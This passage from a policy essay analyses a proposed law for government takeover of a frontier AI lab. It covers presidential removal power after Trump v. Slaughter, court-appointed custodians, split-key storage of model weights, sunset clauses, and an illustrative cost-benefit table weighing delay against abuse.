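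Politicians might also use the law for aims unrelated to safety. R Street Institute notes that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. His plan doesn't involve seizing a lab for being dangerous, but a government that wanted a stake in a lab could use the threat of a takeover to bargain for one.

### Whom the President can dismiss

The obvious protection against a head of state is a custodian he can't dismiss. For much of the twentieth century, Congress put agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under several commissioners with fixed terms, whom the President could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

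That protection largely disappeared on 29 June 2026. President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without alleging any misconduct. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that he could do so and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President alone, who must therefore be free to remove those who exercise it for him. He wrote that an agency uses executive power whenever it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties.

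Taking over a private company fits that description. *Collins v. Yellen* had already let the President dismiss the FHFA's single director, and after *Slaughter*, a five-member commission in the same role would very probably have no more protection from dismissal.

Roberts defended the result on grounds of accountability, arguing that voters know whom to blame when power is used badly. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that the Court had turned the duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" (quoted in Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Whatever its merits for the FTC, the accountability argument is weak for a seized model, because voters can judge only what they know about, and they may never learn that an official used the model to spy on an opponent.

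On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over an allegation in a letter from FHFA director Bill Pulte that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that five justices upheld the governors' protection and let Cook stay in office during her lawsuit. The President can remove a governor only for a sufficiently serious cause, and must first give notice and a chance to reply. The justices did not decide whether the allegation was true or would be sufficient cause.

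The majority based the exception on history, treating the Federal Reserve as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in the early republic and left largely outside presidential control. The Congressional Research Service calls this the only exception so far. It suggests that the Court may look for similar founding-era models when other officials claim protection, but none exists for an agency that runs an AI lab.

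Two boards vote on most takeovers under Dodd-Frank, and the Supreme Court has upheld protection from removal without cause for only one of them, the Federal Reserve's. That independence would make the governors' consent to an AI lab takeover valuable, but giving them a vote could expose it to a legal challenge. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) points out that the Court left open how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors keep this protection. A lab that sued could argue that deciding who runs an AI company has nothing to do with monetary policy.

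Congress might pass a takeover law with a custodian protected from dismissal anyway and hope that the courts accept it. That could leave the country worse off than having no law. When the Supreme Court finds such a protection unconstitutional, it usually strikes it and keeps the rest of the statute, as Roberts notes in a footnote in *Slaughter*. The government would then have the takeover power and a custodian whom the President could dismiss at will. To prevent this, Congress could specify that the whole power lapses if a court strikes down the protection.

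A court could instead appoint the custodian. Federal judges have life tenure, and they already appoint receivers for companies in fraud cases. A court-appointed receiver who only manages the lab, without making rules or prosecuting anyone, has a better claim to independence than a commissioner. That claim is not secure, because *Slaughter* raised doubts about the lower-ranking officers whom courts and department heads appoint, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A judge with little relevant experience would also have to supervise the frontier lab.

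### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Requiring several bodies to consent has some value even if the President can dismiss their members. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum and a supermajority vote, though these rules may make an agency slow or unable to act.

The effect of dismissing commissioners also depends on how the law counts votes. Suppose a takeover needs four of a commission's five votes, and the President dismisses the two members who oppose it. If the law counts only the members in office, the remaining three can approve the takeover unanimously. If it always requires four votes, they can't approve it until the Senate confirms someone new. But the four-vote rule would also let a president protect a friendly lab from a justified takeover by dismissing two members.

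Judicial review is the strongest check, since the President can't dismiss federal judges. It would need to be far more thorough than the 24-hour review in Dodd-Frank. The judge should decide whether the trigger was met, with access to the full evidence and to technical experts who don't work for either side. The company must also keep the right to sue, which at Fannie Mae passed to the conservator. A takeover law could leave that right with the old directors and set aside some of the lab's money for their lawyers. Even then, judges often defer to officials on national security, and a judge who sees secret evidence from only one side will struggle to question that evidence.

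Custody should end unless Congress passes a new law to extend it. National emergencies work the opposite way. The President can veto a resolution to end one, so Congress usually needs two-thirds of both houses. Trump vetoed such a resolution in 2019 to keep an emergency on the Mexican border in force. Larkfield's receiver needed about four months, so a first term of 120 days seems reasonable. Congress might still renew custody out of fear, as it repeatedly renewed temporary surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001. An expiry date also wouldn't remove copies made before custody ended.

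A ban on using or training the seized model would address the central problem, but it can't be total, because the custodian has to run the model to find out what went wrong and may have to train it further to repair the fault. An official who wanted a hacking tool could then describe the work as a safety test. The law could permit only tests on isolated machines, with an outside inspector watching, and forbid any transfer of the model or its outputs to another agency. Criminal penalties would help less than they seem to, because the President directs federal prosecutors and can pardon federal crimes.

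Dividing the access key makes secret use harder. Suppose five people each hold part of the key to an encrypted copy of the weights. Each has a 20 per cent chance of giving in to improper pressure, independently of the others, and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in a real emergency.

| Holders needed to open the file | Chance that enough give in | Chance that too few are reachable |
|---|---|---|
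| Any three | 5.8 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| All five | 0.03 per cent | 41 per cent |

Requiring any three of the five holders to agree is the better compromise here, but only if the holders are independent. If all five work for agencies whose heads the President can dismiss, he can keep replacing those heads until three holders agree. The parts should therefore go to holders who don't answer to the same person, such as a court, the lab's old directors and a university. Encryption also protects only a stored model, because the lab has to decrypt any model it runs for customers.

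Public reports make it harder to extend custody unnoticed or to use it for other purposes. Each month, a custodian could publish which models are running, for whom, how many copies exist and when control will end, without helping an attacker much. But the government could still classify the most important facts, and a dishonest custodian could publish false reports. The outside inspector should therefore be able to report directly to Congress.

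Compensation is the weakest restraint on an official who wants power. It goes to the shareholders, while the people who suffer from surveillance or a stolen election get nothing. A standing federal fund pays most judgments against the United States, so the agency that seized the lab might not have to pay anything from its own budget. Most large claims would go to the Court of Federal Claims, which heard the AIG case. Its judges serve fixed terms, and in *Slaughter* the Supreme Court left open whether the President can dismiss them too. Fairness still requires compensation, and the prospect of a very large bill may make Congress more careful about renewing custody.

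### Weighing delay against abuse

Most of these safeguards take time, and a delayed takeover prevents less harm. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how the two effects interact.

Suppose an emergency would do 100 units of harm if nobody intervened. Suppose also that half of the alarms are real and that an immediate takeover would prevent 80 per cent of the harm. On average, each immediate takeover averts 40 units (0.5 × 100 × 0.8). In a fast emergency, such as a model spreading across the internet, this benefit halves with every two days of delay. In a slow one, such as a lab that keeps selling a model with poor safeguards, it halves every 30 days. A custodian who abuses the power does 500 units of harm.

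| Procedure | Delay | Chance of abuse | Expected harm from abuse | Harm averted: fast / slow | Net benefit: fast / slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official decides | None | 10 per cent | 50 | 40 / 40 | −10 / −10 |
| A court approves first | 3 days | 3 per cent | 15 | 14 / 37 | −1 / 22 |
| A court and a commission approve, and the key is divided | 14 days | 1 per cent | 5 | 0 / 29 | −5 / 24 |
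| Immediate freeze, then takeover if a court approves | 3 days | 3 per cent | 17 | 34 / 39 | 17 / 22 |

In the freeze in the last row, cloud providers lock the lab's accounts at once, but nobody takes custody of the model. The calculation assumes that this saves three-quarters of the benefit that waiting would lose, and that a wrongful freeze does two units of harm on average.

With these numbers, letting one official decide does more harm than good even in a fast emergency. Waiting for a court works well when the danger grows slowly but takes too long when it grows fast. The immediate freeze does best overall because speed matters most for stopping the model, whereas the risk of abuse comes mainly from having custody of it. A freeze would be less effective at a lab that owns its data centres, since the managers could ignore it.

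The result depends heavily on how much harm abuse would do. If abuse would do 1,500 units of harm instead of 500, only the 14-day procedure still produces a benefit, and only in a slow emergency. Above about 2,900 units, no procedure does. Someone who thinks an AI-enabled coup could be permanent will put the harm from abuse that high and reject any takeover power, but someone who also thinks an escaped model could be equally catastrophic will raise the harm from the emergency as well. Whether a takeover power produces a benefit depends on the ratio between these two harms, which nobody can measure.

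The chance of abuse is just as uncertain, and it depends heavily on who can dismiss whom. The 14-day procedure looks good in a slow emergency because the extra approvals cut that chance from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. If the President can replace the commissioners and most of the key holders, the chance may stay at 3 per cent. If it does, the net benefit falls from 24 units to 14, well below what a court alone would achieve in three days.
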